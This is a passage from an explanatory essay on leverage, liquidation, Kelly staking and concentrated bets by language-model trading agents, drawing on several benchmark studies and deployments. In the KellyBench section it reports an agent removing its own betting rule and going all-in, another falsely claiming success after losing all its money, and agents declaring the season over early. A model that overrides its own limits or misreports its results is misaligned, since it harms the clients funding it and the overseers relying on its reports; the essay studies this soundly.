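# Leverage and concentrated bets by language-model agents that manage money

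## How leverage, position size and ruin work

A language-model trading agent is a language model, such as Claude or GPT-5, connected to software that calls it repeatedly and carries out each answer as a trade or a bet. Such agents now trade stocks, currencies, crypto derivatives and sports bets. Much of this is paper trading, with live prices and pretend money, but some agents handle real money. In *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe 3,505 accounts that members of the public funded with ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. Agents running a Qwen3 model traded those accounts for 21 days in February and March 2026.

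An agent usually decides what to buy and how much to stake, and on some venues it also decides how much to borrow. The size of the stake can matter more than the choice of asset. A bettor who wins 60% of the time at even odds will still lose nearly everything if the bets are big enough. So the people who fund these accounts have good reason to ask whether agents take positions that are too large or too concentrated in one asset.

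### The trading loop

In October 2025 a company called Nof1 ran a contest, Alpha Arena, in which it gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, published by Nof1, describes the setup in detail. Every two or three minutes, the software sent each model a new prompt. The prompt combined fixed instructions about fees, position sizing and the format of the answer with live data on recent prices, volumes and technical indicators for six cryptocurrencies. It also included the state of the account (cash, total value, open positions and return so far) and the model's Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns.

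The model then returned a coin, a direction, a quantity and a leverage multiple, along with a confidence score, a short justification and an exit plan. The direction was either long, a bet that the price would rise, or short, a bet that it would fall. The exit plan gave a price at which to take profit, a stop-loss price at which to close the position and limit the loss, and a condition that would invalidate the reason for the trade. Software turned the answer into an order. The models had no record of their earlier decisions beyond what the account data showed.

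In one trade on 19 October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had $10,259 in its account and ordered 0.62 bitcoin at 20x leverage. It set a profit target of $111,000 and a stop at $106,361, and the order filled at $108,026. Over the next 15 hours and 44 minutes, the software queried the model 443 times, and it chose to hold every time. The position closed automatically when the price crossed the target.

Other systems add memory, web search or several models with different jobs, but the cycle is much the same. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes it as perceiving the market, drawing on memory, reasoning, executing and learning from the outcome. The harness is everything around the model: the prompts, the displayed data, the user's settings, the tools and the software that sends orders. Barton and colleagues call roughly this the "operating layer". In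 their deployment, order-checking software in the harness rejected any trade above the account's maximum size, whatever the model had written. The user's "Trade Size" slider only changed the guidance in the prompt, so the model could depart from it.

### Perpetual futures, margin and liquidation

In that trade, Claude bought a perpetual future on bitcoin, and the account never held any coins. *Fundamentals of Perpetual Futures* (He, Manela and colleagues, 2022) calls these contracts by far the most popular derivative in crypto markets, with more than $100 billion traded on a typical day. An ordinary future expires on a fixed date, when its price must meet the price of the underlying asset (the spot price). A perpetual future never expires, so funding payments are used to keep its price close to spot. When the future trades above spot, holders of long positions pay holders of short positions,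 typically every eight hours, which gives traders a reason to sell the future. When it trades below spot, short holders pay long holders.

Both sides put up margin, a deposit against losses. According to Hyperliquid's *Margining*, the deposit for opening a position equals the position's value divided by the leverage the trader selects. With $1,000 of margin at 20x, a trader controls $20,000 of bitcoin. Gains, losses and funding are all calculated on this full market value, called the notional. On the exchange Binance, the funding rate is 0.01% when the future and spot prices are close. If the trader pays that rate on $20,000 every eight hours, funding costs $6 a day, or 0.6% of the $1,000 deposit.

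Liquidation is the forced closing of a position when losses have used up most of its margin. It starts when equity falls below the exchange's maintenance margin, which Hyperliquid's *Liquidations* puts at half the deposit required at the asset's maximum leverage. For an asset with a 40x maximum, that deposit is 2.5% of notional, so the maintenance margin is 1.25%. The exchange first sends orders to close the position on the open market, and the trader keeps any remaining margin. If the market cannot absorb the orders and equity falls below two thirds of the maintenance margin, a backstop fund takes over the position and the remaining margin.

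How far can the price fall first? Take a long position with its own separate margin (an "isolated" position), chosen leverage L and a maintenance rate m. Hyperliquid's formula then reduces to

fall before liquidation = (1/L − m) / (1 − m).

With a maintenance margin of 1.25%, a 5x position is liquidated after the price falls about 19%, a 20x position after a fall of 3.8%, and a 40x position after 1.3%. Claude's bitcoin trade had a liquidation price of $103,972, which was 3.75% below its entry price and close to the 20x figure.

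The risk of a 3.8% move depends on how volatile the asset is. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) sorted 6,400 positions on Hyperliquid by market volatility at entry. Hourly returns had a standard deviation of about 0.31% in the calmest sixth and 1.75% in the most volatile. Over a day, that is roughly 1.5% and 8.6%, on the usual assumption that one hour's move does not predict the next. The 3.8% move that liquidates a 20x position is therefore about two and a half daily standard deviations in the calmest group but less than half of one in the most volatile, where an ordinary bad afternoon would liquidate it.

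Liquidation also makes a temporary loss permanent. If bitcoin falls 5% and then recovers, a trader with an isolated 5x position ends up where they started, minus funding payments, while a trader at 20x has already been liquidated and misses the recovery.

### Chosen leverage and effective leverage

The leverage chosen for a single trade does not show how much of the account is at risk. Suppose an account holds $10,000 and its only position is the $20,000 one above, with $1,000 of margin at 20x. Its effective leverage, meaning the notional of all positions divided by the value of the whole account, is 2x. It would also be 2x if the trader had opened the same position with $4,000 of margin at 5x. In both cases, a 1% move in bitcoin changes the account's value by 2%.

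Under isolated margin, the chosen leverage determines when the exchange liquidates a position, and higher leverage can lead to a smaller loss. Suppose the price drops 10% and stays there. The 20x position is closed early and loses at most its $1,000 of margin, a tenth of the account. The 5x position stays open and is down $2,000. Under cross margin, Hyperliquid's default, the whole account backs the position and the chosen multiple has no effect on the liquidation price. In this example, the price would have to fall about 49% to trigger liquidation, and nearly the whole account would be lost.

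The two measures differ widely in practice. Barton and colleagues followed a fleet of agents, mostly paper accounts running the model qwen3.7-plus, from June to August 2026. Median chosen leverage was 5.0x and median effective leverage was 0.096x. The typical account had positions worth less than a tenth of its value, even though the multiple on each trade makes these agents look aggressive.

On 20 October 2025, Claude's account in Alpha Arena held ether at 15x leverage, the coin XRP at 8x and bitcoin at 20x. The three positions had a combined notional value of about $91,200 on an account worth $12,300, which is 7.4x effective leverage. A 1% fall in all three coins would have cost 7.4% of the account. Stop-loss orders limited the planned losses. The bitcoin stop was set 1.5% below the entry price, for an intended loss of about $1,000, or a tenth of the account when the trade opened. Leverage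 overstates the risk of a position with a tight stop, provided the stop fills near its price, which it may not do in a crash.

### Concentration

If an investor puts $10,000 into one asset whose daily returns have a standard deviation of 5%, a typical day's swing is $500. If the investor instead splits the money equally among ten assets that are just as volatile but uncorrelated with each other, each $1,000 holding typically swings by $50. Uncorrelated swings partly cancel because their variances add up, not their standard deviations, so the portfolio's typical swing is $50 × √10, or about $158. If all the assets have the same expected return, splitting the money reduces the risk by more than two thirds without lowering the expected return.

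The benefit of diversification fades quickly when assets move together. With a correlation of 0.7 between every pair, the same ten holdings swing by about $427 a day, not much better than one asset. Concentration therefore means the share of an account's risk that sits in one asset or in assets that move together, and counting tickers can badly understate it. Bitcoin made up three quarters of the notional in Claude's account, and all three positions were long. The exit plan for XRP included abandoning that trade if bitcoin fell below $105,000, which makes sense only if the two coins tend to fall together. That looks to me too close to a single bet on crypto.

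### Why a favourable bet can ruin the bettor

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a bet on heads pays even money, the bettor gains an average of 20 cents per dollar staked. The average gain therefore rises with every extra dollar staked.

But winnings and losses compound. If the bettor stakes a fraction f of current wealth each time, a win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. If ten tosses produce the expected six heads, a bettor who stakes 20% each time ends with 1.2⁶ × 0.8⁴ = 1.22 times the starting wealth, a gain of 22%. A bettor who stakes 40% ends with 1.4⁶ × 0.6⁴ = 0.98 times the starting wealth, a loss of about 2%, even though heads came up as often as expected.

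Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, which gives the long-run growth rate per toss:

g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), so f = 0.2. For any even-money bet with a chance p of winning above one half, f = 2p − 1. This is the Kelly criterion, the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run for a known edge. Kelly (1956) derived it in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* for an imaginary gambler who gets early word of results, such as baseball results, over a wire that sometimes transmits them wrongly. Kelly noted that staking everything on each bet maximises expected wealth, but that a gambler who kept doing so "would be broke with probability one".

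The table starts with $25 and runs for 300 tosses.

| Stake per toss | Average gain per toss | Log growth per toss | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | +1.50% | $2,279 | $9,506 |
| 20% (Kelly) | 4% | +2.01% | $10,504 | $3.2 million |
| 40% | 8% | −0.24% | $12 | $266 billion |
| 100% | 20% | minus infinity | $0 | over $10²⁵ |

The mean rises sharply while the median collapses, because a handful of extremely lucky sequences account for almost all of the mean. Growth turns negative at a stake of about 39%. Betting too much also does more harm than betting too little. Half the Kelly stake still produces three quarters of the maximum growth, while double the Kelly stake produces negative growth.

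In practice nobody knows the edge exactly, and overestimating it is expensive. If the coin really lands heads 55% of the time, a bettor who believes in 60% and stakes 20% of their wealth on each toss has a growth rate of almost exactly zero, because the oversized bets cancel the benefit of the edge. Full Kelly brings large losses even when the estimate is right. If the coin does land heads 60% of the time, four tails in a row still remove 59% of the bettor's wealth, and such a run is close to certain somewhere in 300 tosses.

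People do not find this obvious. Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 finance students and young professionals $25 each and half an hour to bet on this coin, told them the odds, and paid out winnings up to $250. 28% of the players went bust, and 18 players bet their entire balance on a single toss at some point. Quite a few believed in doubling their bets after losses. This is a form of loss chasing, which means betting a larger share of the remaining money after a loss.

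Trading leaderboards can mislead because, over a short enough run, a bettor who takes ruinous risks will often look like a winner. In Haghani and Dewey's simulations, betting a steady 10% to 20% of the bankroll reached the $250 cap about 95% of the time. Betting a steady 40% still reached it about 70% of the time, even though that stake has a negative growth rate.

### From coins to portfolios

The same lesson applies to markets, where there are many possible outcomes and the odds are unknown. Growth is roughly the mean return minus half the variance. Leverage of L multiplies the mean by L and the variance by L², so growth is about Lμ − L²σ²/2, where μ is the mean return above the cost of borrowing and σ is the standard deviation of the unleveraged asset. Growth peaks at L = μ/σ² and falls to zero at twice that leverage. The approximation is fairly accurate for moderate bets. For the coin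 at a 20% stake, it gives growth of 2.1%, and the true figure is 2.0%. At a 40% stake it gives +0.3%, but the true figure is −0.24%, so it is too inaccurate for close calls about very large bets.

The investment firm Elm Wealth had models bet on stocks and bonds in a simulated game after reading the next day's newspaper front page. In the firm's report, *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 8.3% a day on average, with a standard deviation of 53.3%. Subtracting half the variance (14.2%) from the average return gives compound growth of about −6% a day, even though the average return was positive.

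Kelly's rule has no place for how the bettor feels about risk. In 1969 the economist Robert Merton, in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection Under Uncertainty*, worked out how much an investor should hold given a stated level of risk aversion. The result is known as the Merton share:

fraction of wealth = expected return above the safe rate / (risk aversion × variance).

Elm Wealth (2017) gives the example of an asset with an expected excess return of 4% and a standard deviation of 16%. An investor with risk aversion of 3 should put 4% / (3 × 0.16²) = 52% of their wealth into it. With risk aversion of 1, the formula becomes Kelly's and the share rises to 156%, so the investor has to borrow. By the growth approximation, the first investor's wealth grows about 1.7 percentage points faster than the safe rate, and the Kelly investor's grows about 3.1 points faster but with three times the volatility.

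Multiplying the Merton share by the asset's volatility gives another form of the same rule:

target volatility of the portfolio = Sharpe ratio / risk aversion.

In the example, that is 0.25/3, or 8.3%. This version is easier to apply to an agent because anyone with the account history can measure how much the account's value swings, while the return the model expected on each trade may not be recorded. The Sharpe ratio and the volatility must cover the same period. For its newspaper game, Elm Wealth assumed a Sharpe ratio of 0.3 *per day*, which is enormous by market standards, and risk aversion between 2 and 4. Even with these generous assumptions, the target is 7.5% to 15% a day.

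### Three meanings of "too much risk"

Critics of trading agents can mean quite different things by this complaint, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A position may be called too large because it exceeds what theory recommends. A stake above Kelly brings more volatility and less growth, so it is hard to defend for any investor who values steady compounding. Below Kelly, the recommended stake is the Merton share, which depends on the investor's tolerance for risk. A weakness of this standard is that it requires an estimate of the agent's edge. If the agent has no edge, its Kelly stake is zero and any position is too large. A few weeks of trading provide little evidence of edge. Even a trader with an excellent annual Sharpe ratio of 1 has an expected monthly return of only 0.29 standard deviations, so luck affects a month's result much more than skill does.

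Large bets may also carry more risk than the client asked for. Elm Wealth told its models to play as "a typical middle-aged, wealthy investor", and the accounts in Barton and colleagues' deployments came with a risk setting from 1 to 5. An agent that bets full Kelly, the size that maximizes long-run growth, has failed its client if that client is a cautious retiree. A client who wants a long-shot bet and gets one has no such complaint, even if the odds are poor.

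The remaining comparison, with people, is useful for anyone choosing between an agent and a human trader, or between an agent and their own judgment, but people are an uneven standard. An agent could take less risk than Haghani and Dewey's players and still be reckless. Those players staked 15% on average, safely below Kelly, but more than a quarter of them went bust because their bets swung between tiny and huge.

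Research on how well these agents perform points towards three views. One is that language models size their bets badly even when they can state the right formula. Another is that how much risk an agent takes depends much more on the settings and instructions around the model than on the model itself. The third is that agents, despite their faults, are steadier than the people they would replace.

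## The case that language models bet too much

Critics usually concede that language models are tolerable at picking a direction, but say that the models bet too much, even though they can explain the correct theory of bet sizing when asked. Jerry Bell, Victor Haghani and James White of Elm Wealth took this position in June 2026, after four models had traded on the next day's news in their simulated game. They judged that Claude and ChatGPT predicted the direction of markets about as well as expert humans, but that all four models took far more risk than their instructions called for.

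### Trading on tomorrow's newspaper

The game is called the Crystal Ball Challenge. The player sees a front page of the *Wall Street Journal* a day before publication, with any mention of market prices blacked out. Wednesday's paper, for example, reports Tuesday's events. A player who sees it trades at Monday's closing prices, and the trade ends at Tuesday's closing prices. The player can bet on or against the S&P 500 index of US shares and 30-year US Treasury bonds, and can borrow money to do so. The game covers 15 trading days, one from each year from 2008 to 2022.

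Each model started with $1 million of play money and played the game ten times. It received the text of each page and had to reason from the news, without market data. Elm told each model to play as a typical wealthy, middle-aged investor whose financial wealth was all in the $1 million and whose pension covered basic living costs. Such an investor could take some risk but would strongly want to avoid losing everything.

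| Model | Average final wealth | Hit ratio | Sharpe ratio (per day) | Mean stock bet | Mean bond bet | Daily standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $2,594,258 | 60.7% | 0.31 | 10.8x | 7.8x | 33.3% |
| GPT-5 | $1,472,347 | 54.3% | 0.21 | 6.9x | 5.6x | 19.4% |
| Grok 4 Fast | $968,181 | 48.8% | 0.12 | 11.9x | 11.3x | 34.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $492,357 | 42.3% | 0.02 | 11.7x | 11.2x | 38.5% |

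The hit ratio is the share of bets that went in the right direction, and the bet sizes are effective leverage.

Elm's Merton target for this investor was a daily standard deviation of 7.5% to 15%, assuming a Sharpe ratio of 0.3 for every model, about what Claude achieved. The models' actual daily standard deviations ranged from 19% to 39%. Using each model's own Sharpe ratio lowers the upper limit of the target to 10.5% for GPT-5, 6% for Grok and 1% for Gemini.

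Grok lost roughly half its account on one ordinary bad day. It had bet that stocks would fall and bonds would rise, at an average of about 15x leverage each, but stocks rose 2.7% and bonds fell 0.8%. A 12x position loses everything when the market moves 8.3% the wrong way. According to Elm Wealth, the US stock market has moved by more than 5% on 23 days since 2000 and by more than 9% on seven.

Elm also asked the four models how they would play the biased-coin game from Haghani and Dewey's experiment, and all four gave excellent answers based on the Kelly criterion. Bell and colleagues conclude that the models understood how to take risk in the coin game but did not connect it with investing in stocks and bonds.

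Overconfidence could also explain the contrast. The player knows the odds in the coin game, but in the newspaper game a model first has to estimate how often it will be right. A model that overestimates this will bet too much even if it applies the formula perfectly. Elm Wealth replies that no reasonable expectation could justify such large bets.

Suppose every bet wins or loses the same amount, the two markets are independent, and the investor has a risk aversion of 2, the low end of Elm's range. To justify the size of their bets, Claude, Grok and Gemini would then have needed to expect a hit ratio of 71% to 74%. GPT-5 would have needed about 63%, the ratio a handful of senior professional traders achieved in the same game. So Elm's reply works against the first three models but is much weaker against GPT-5.

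The models also may not have calculated their bets at all. Elm published each model's smallest and largest bet for each day, and Gemini's were all multiples of five, on all 15 days and in both markets. Gemini seems to have picked round numbers rather than worked out its stakes from an estimated edge.

### Were the days unusually volatile?

Elm Wealth's *When a Crystal Ball Isn't Enough to Make You Rich* (2024) explains that the firm drew all 15 days in the game from the more volatile half of trading days. A third had employment reports and another third had announcements from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Elm told its human players this but not the models. A model that expected ordinary days could therefore have looked reckless even if its stakes were reasonable given what it knew.

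Over the 15 days, the typical published market move (the root mean square) was 1.65% for stocks and 1.20% for bonds. On ordinary days, assuming typical moves of 1% for stocks (about 16% a year) and 0.8% for bonds, the same stakes would have produced daily swings of roughly 12% to 13% for GPT-5 and 20% to 26% for the other three.

GPT-5 would therefore fall inside Elm's range of 7.5% to 15%. The others would still be above it, but by much less, and an investor at the bold end could justify their stakes by expecting a hit ratio of about 65%, which is optimistic but not absurd for someone who has seen the next day's front page. The unannounced volatility probably explains a good part of the excess, but not all of it. An investor who sees a front page about a Federal Reserve decision also has reason to expect that markets may have moved a lot that day.

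Whether some of the models bet too much depends on the standard. Dividing a model's average return by the variance of its returns gives the multiple of its actual stakes that would have made its wealth grow fastest, known as the Kelly amount. That multiple is about 0.9 for Claude, 1.0 for GPT-5, 0.37 for Grok and 0.07 for Gemini. This approximation is rough for bets this large, but Claude and GPT-5 also come out no higher than full Kelly in a day-by-day calculation from the average stakes. With hindsight, those two took more risk than a typical wealthy investor would want, but no more than an investor seeking the fastest growth would. Grok bet nearly three times the Kelly amount and Gemini about fifteen times, which is too much for any investor who cares about compounding.

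Elm's own what-if calculations also indicate that the models bet too much. If Grok had made every bet 60% smaller, it would have finished with $1.27 million on average instead of $968,000. With bets 90% smaller, Gemini would have finished with $1.005 million instead of $492,000. Both versions use the same guesses about direction, so Gemini's entire loss came from the size of its bets.

These comparisons rest on only 15 days, and the ten runs per model add less evidence than they seem to because they often made the same bets. Claude was on the same side of the stock market in all ten runs on 13 of the 15 days. Even Grok, the least consistent model, took the same side in all its runs on ten days. The effective sample is closer to 30 bets per model (15 days in two markets) than to 300. Someone making 30 calls by coin toss would get between 41% and 59% right about two thirds of the time. Gemini's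 42.3% is inside that range and Claude's 60.7% is barely outside it. Claude's profit also depended heavily on a single day when stocks fell 3.5% and bonds rose 2.7%, which roughly doubled its account.

So the experiment provides little evidence about which model is best at reading the news. Its evidence about stakes is firmer, because the size of a bet is known whether or not the bet paid off.

Elm has a commercial interest in finding that language models need help with sizing bets. The firm manages money for clients, and Advisor Perspectives, which reprinted the article in August 2026, identifies all three authors as senior figures there. Haghani and White have also written a book about investment sizing. However, the article gives enough detail for readers to check the calculations, and the average bets and market moves in its appendix reproduce Claude's reported return of about 10.5% a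 day.

### A season of football betting

The Crystal Ball game leaves some doubt about how much risk the imaginary investor wanted. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), which the company General Reasoning published in April 2026, gives agents a clearer goal. It tells them to make their betting money grow as much as possible in the long run, which is the goal that the Kelly criterion serves. An agent with this goal has no reason to stake more than the criterion recommends.

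The test simulates the 2023–24 season of the English Premier League, the top division of English football, over 120 matchdays. On each matchday the agent sees the fixtures and real bookmakers' odds, and can bet on a home win, a draw, an away win, or more or fewer than 2.5 goals. It has results going back to 1993, detailed player statistics and a computer where it can write and run its own prediction software. After the matches, the test software settles the bets and supplies the new data, and the agent can revise its approach. A full season takes 500 to 1,000 tool calls, or separate actions such as running a program or placing a bet.

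The agent has to place at least one bet per matchday, but a penny is enough, so the rules don't force it to take large risks. A profit is hard to make, however, because the odds include a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3%, which costs a bettor with no special insight around 5 pence for every pound staked.

Each of five models played the season five times, on its highest reasoning setting. All of them lost money on average.

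| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Runs ruined | Stakes actually placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 of 5 | 4–8% of the money left; pennies in one run |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 of 5 | 15–25% of the Kelly stake, often a minimum of £2–5 from a £220 start |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 of 5 | fixed 5%, quarter-Kelly or full Kelly |
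| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 of 5 | flat stakes, or 5–10% of the Kelly stake |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 of 5 | improvised flat stakes; Kelly code rarely run |

Only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit, and even the best of these, by GPT-5.4, depended a lot on luck. GPT-5.4 consistently staked 8% of its money, reached 2.3 times its starting amount, then lost ten bets in a row. A bet of £8.64 at odds of 10 on Arsenal against Aston Villa returned £86.40, and that win accounts for roughly all of the run's final profit.

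Making a profit was probably possible. A human analyst with two years' experience of football models spent a week on the task and made 5.1%, placing only 39 bets all season. That result could also be luck, since the analyst's own probabilities implied a 38% chance of losing money. All the runs also share the same matches, so an unusual season would have affected every model. GPT-5.4's 8% loss and Claude's 11% loss are too close to rank the two.

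### How six runs lost everything

Bettors who stake a small fraction of their remaining money can lose for a long time without going broke, because their stakes shrink as their money does. Bettors who do go broke have usually bet in some other way.

A software failure ruined one of Kimi's runs. The agent had built a prediction system but never ran it. After about fifty garbled commands in a row, a malformed order put 98% of the money on a match between Burnley and Luton. Nothing suggests that the agent chose that amount, so it is hard to call this a misjudged bet. The other ruined Kimi run is a much clearer case of overbetting. The agent removed its rule against betting on unlikely winners, then overrode its own Kelly calculation and put all its remaining money on its final bet.

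Gemini's three failures were slower. One run placed thirteen bets on the second matchday, worth 38% of its money in total, and never recovered. Another lowered its standards until it accepted bets on which its own estimates predicted a 10% loss. The third staked a flat £10 every time, which is 4.5% of the initial £220 but 20% of a £50 balance, so the effect was the same as loss chasing. The agent in this run also wrote code for Kelly staking but never executed it, and when the money was gone it wrote that it had "successfully met the system's objective".

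The GLM-5 run that went bankrupt on matchday 76 used a cautious rule, staking a quarter of the Kelly amount. Quarter-Kelly protects against moderate errors in the estimated edge, but if the estimate is far too high, a quarter of the Kelly amount can still be a large bet.

### Knowing the formula and using it

Grady and colleagues found that nearly every model discussed Kelly staking in its reasoning, but far fewer used it when betting. In 9 of the 25 runs, the agent had no principled way to size its bets when it placed them, and in 7 it had written Kelly code that it never called. Kimi's version of the formula was correct and cut the stake to a quarter for safety, but repeated formatting errors kept the betting process from reaching it.

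This gap differs from the one in the Crystal Ball game, where the models answered one question well and a similar one poorly. Here they often named the right method for the task but failed to follow it through hundreds of steps of coding and betting. Some of the failures had little to do with money. In 13 of the runs the agent failed to use the betting tools properly, and in 8 it announced that the season was over while matches remained. An agent that cannot reliably place an order will also size its orders badly, but better software around the model might fix that without improving its judgment.

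The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a library of more than 30 papers on sports prediction and betting, including some on the Kelly criterion, and its average result got slightly worse. It did better when they gave it the detailed checklist that experts had written to grade the agents' strategies. It lost an average of 0.7% over three runs with the checklist, although it still skipped some of the instructions. The checklist covers forecasting as well as bet sizing, so the improvement cannot be attributed to bet sizing alone.

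A model can also depart from Kelly without betting too much. GPT-5.4 discussed the formula at length but used simple percentages in every run, and it had the best average result of the five. In one run it compared its forecasts with the bookmakers' odds, concluded that it could not beat them, and bet a penny at a time on 60% of matchdays. The Kelly stake for a bettor with no edge is zero, so these penny bets were the closest to correct Kelly betting in the experiment.

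*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, a 2025 paper, offers some evidence of better bet sizing. In it, models staked a made-up currency on whether other language models would answer test questions correctly. Qwen 3 Max Thinking behaved much like a Kelly bettor, staking large amounts where the answer was fairly predictable and tiny amounts where it was not. Grok 4 Expert and Mistral Large 2 were more erratic, and in three runs one or the other overspent its budget by about 0.2%. The bets were short and simple, and the models did not have to manage a season-long software project. Qwen's result therefore shows that a model can scale its stakes to its confidence under easy conditions, which is enough to refute the claim that language models cannot size bets at all.

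### Bad forecasts or big bets?

A trader can lose money because the forecasts are poor or because the bets are too large, and the remedy depends on which it is. Elm calculated that smaller bets would have turned Grok's and Gemini's losses in the Crystal Ball game into profits, so the problem there was bet size. In KellyBench, smaller bets would not have turned the losses into profits.

The researchers compared each model's probabilities with those implied by the bookmakers' odds, using log loss. Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so a lower score is better. On the bets they placed, all five models scored worse than the bookmakers. The gap was 0.016 for GPT-5.4 and Claude, and between 0.054 and 0.080 for the other three.

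Log loss has a direct link to money. For a bettor who stakes full Kelly at odds with no bookmaker's margin,

average log growth per bet = bookmaker's log loss − bettor's log loss.

A bettor makes money in the long run only if its forecasts are more accurate than the odds. With GPT-5.4's gap of 0.016, a bettor staking full Kelly would lose about 1.6% of its wealth per bet. Over 115 bets, the average number GPT-5.4 placed, that compounds to a loss of roughly 84%, before counting the bookmaker's margin. GPT-5.4 lost only 8%, partly through luck and partly because it staked much less than full Kelly would have required on its mistaken forecasts.

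The first match of the season shows how the formula goes wrong. In one run, Claude's software gave Burnley, a newly promoted team, a 40.1% chance of beating Manchester City, the reigning champions. The odds of 8.0 implied 12.5%. A winning bet at those odds pays seven times the stake in profit, so the full Kelly stake is

(7 × 0.401 − 0.599) / 7 = 31.5% of the money.

Claude bet about a quarter of the Kelly stake, £17 out of £220. If the bookmakers' 12.5% was right, it should have bet nothing. This bet and two smaller ones on the same match lost Claude 12.7% of its money on the opening day. The error was in its 40.1% forecast, not in the arithmetic or the decision to bet only a quarter of the Kelly stake. Claude later found the flaw, rebuilt its forecasts around the bookmakers' odds and finished the season with close to the amount it had started with.

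*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) reports the same problem on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Fixed betting rules turned the models' forecasts into stakes, so the models didn't have to remember to use Kelly. Full Kelly still wiped out many of the forecasters. The rule treats any gap between the forecast and the market as real edge, so it bets most when the gap is largest. Those are often the cases where the forecast is wrong, and one large enough loss ends the run.

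A bettor with no edge loses money on average whatever the stake, and betting more only speeds up the losses. With the margin built into KellyBench's odds, an uninformed bettor who stakes 1% of the remaining money on each of 115 bets loses about 6% on average. At 5% per bet, the average loss is about 25%. Grady and colleagues accordingly blame most of the models' losses on poor forecasting and say that bad risk management made them worse.

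Still, small stakes can protect an agent that badly overrates itself. In its best KellyBench run, Claude tested its strategy on past seasons and got a return of 9,858%, because the answers had leaked into the test data. Anyone who trusted that number would have bet enormous sums, but Claude kept to a quarter of the Kelly stake, with a cap of 8% of its money, and ended the season up 21.5%.

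## The case that settings and instructions decide the risk

The models in the Crystal Ball game and KellyBench had a goal and a great deal of freedom. People who use a trading agent can often constrain it with a risk setting, written instructions and perhaps a limit on the size of each trade. In September 2026, Barton and colleagues argued that these controls shape what an agent does, including how much it bets, more than the model's reasoning does. They work at DX Research Group, a laboratory that builds trading agents, and their evidence comes from two of the group's own fleets. In their account, users fix most of an agent's risk when they set it up.

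If they are right, models' failure to apply the Kelly criterion matters less, because the models rarely decide the stake alone. People who want smaller bets should then look at the settings before looking for a better model.

### Two fleets with the same controls

The first fleet, DX Terminal Pro, was the 21-day deployment with 3,505 ether-funded accounts, called vaults, each with one agent. The agents traded 12 memecoins, tokens with no underlying business and prices that depend on popularity. They could not borrow, so the size of a bet was the share of a vault's spare ether that its agent spent on a purchase. About every five minutes the software called the model, which had to buy, sell or do nothing. Users could change their instructions at any time but could not choose trades themselves. All the agents ran the same Qwen3 model, and the group left the software around it unchanged throughout.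 In DXRG's launch announcement, the founder Timothy Barton described participants as competing by "writing better instructions for the same AI model".

The second fleet, DXAP, began trading on 8 June. By mid-August its users had created between 500 and 599 agents, depending on how they are counted, with 91 to 117 active at a time. The agents traded about 100 perpetual futures on Hyperliquid and chose a leverage multiple for each position, under isolated margin. Most accounts held $10,000 of pretend money, though six users also traded small amounts of real money. Each agent ran at set intervals, from 15 minutes to four hours, or when a trigger it had set went off. On 22 July, 86 of the 91 active agents ran qwen3.7-plus.

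Users of both fleets had the same five sliders, each running from 1 to 5, to set how often to trade, how much risk to take, how large to make each trade, how long to hold and how widely to diversify. They could also write a strategy in ordinary language and give it a priority and an expiry date. Before each call, the software put the slider values and the strategy into the prompt.

In the first fleet, the model followed the sliders closely. Barton and colleagues reported in April 2026 that agents at the lowest trade-size setting spent about 2% of their available ether on a purchase, and agents at the highest spent about 95%. The activity slider raised the share of calls that ended in a trade from 2.8% to 16.8%. The sliders for holding time and diversification had weaker effects, because built-in safety rules also affected those decisions. Agents that spent 95% of their available ether on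 one memecoin were following their settings, although such a bet is reckless by almost any standard in portfolio theory.

### What moved the leverage

In the second fleet, each step up the risk slider went with an extra 0.425x of chosen leverage. The effect is far too consistent to be chance, but it is modest. Moving the slider from 1 to 5 adds only 1.7x, in a fleet where the median position was at 5x.

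Barton and colleagues also found that agent fixed effects absorb 60% of the variance in leverage, because each agent tends to stay near its own usual level. That fits the idea of leverage as a setting. However, the 60% combines the effects of an agent's sliders, strategy text, prompt template, owner and model. The other 40% is variation among the trades of the same agent. Some of it may come from users who changed their settings, but the rest must come from the agent's decisions in particular situations.

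The closest link was with the strategy text. When users named a leverage figure there, it had a rank correlation of 0.836 with the leverage agents used, where 1 would mean that the two always fell in the same order. Users who asked for more leverage generally got more, though not necessarily the exact amount they asked for. For example, agents that took 8x when asked for 5x and 15x when asked for 10x would still have a rank correlation of 1.

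This result is in tension with the paper's summary, which ranks the sliders, displays and order software above "anything written in strategy text". For leverage, a number in the text seems to have been the user's strongest control. The broader claim that settings and instructions decide the risk still holds, because the text also comes from the user, not the model.

Users chose their own settings, which makes the slider result harder to interpret. Someone who sets the risk slider to 5 may also write a more aggressive strategy, so the strategy text may account for part of the 0.425x. Only an experiment that assigned slider positions at random could separate the slider's effect from the text's.

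### The same leverage in calm and wild markets

Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 positions, all closed between 8 June and 24 July, into six groups by volatility, then compared leverage and losses across the groups. They measured volatility from each coin's hourly returns over the day before the agent entered the position.

| Volatility group | Hourly volatility | Median chosen leverage | Median notional | Liquidation rate | Median return |
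|---|---|---|---|---|---|
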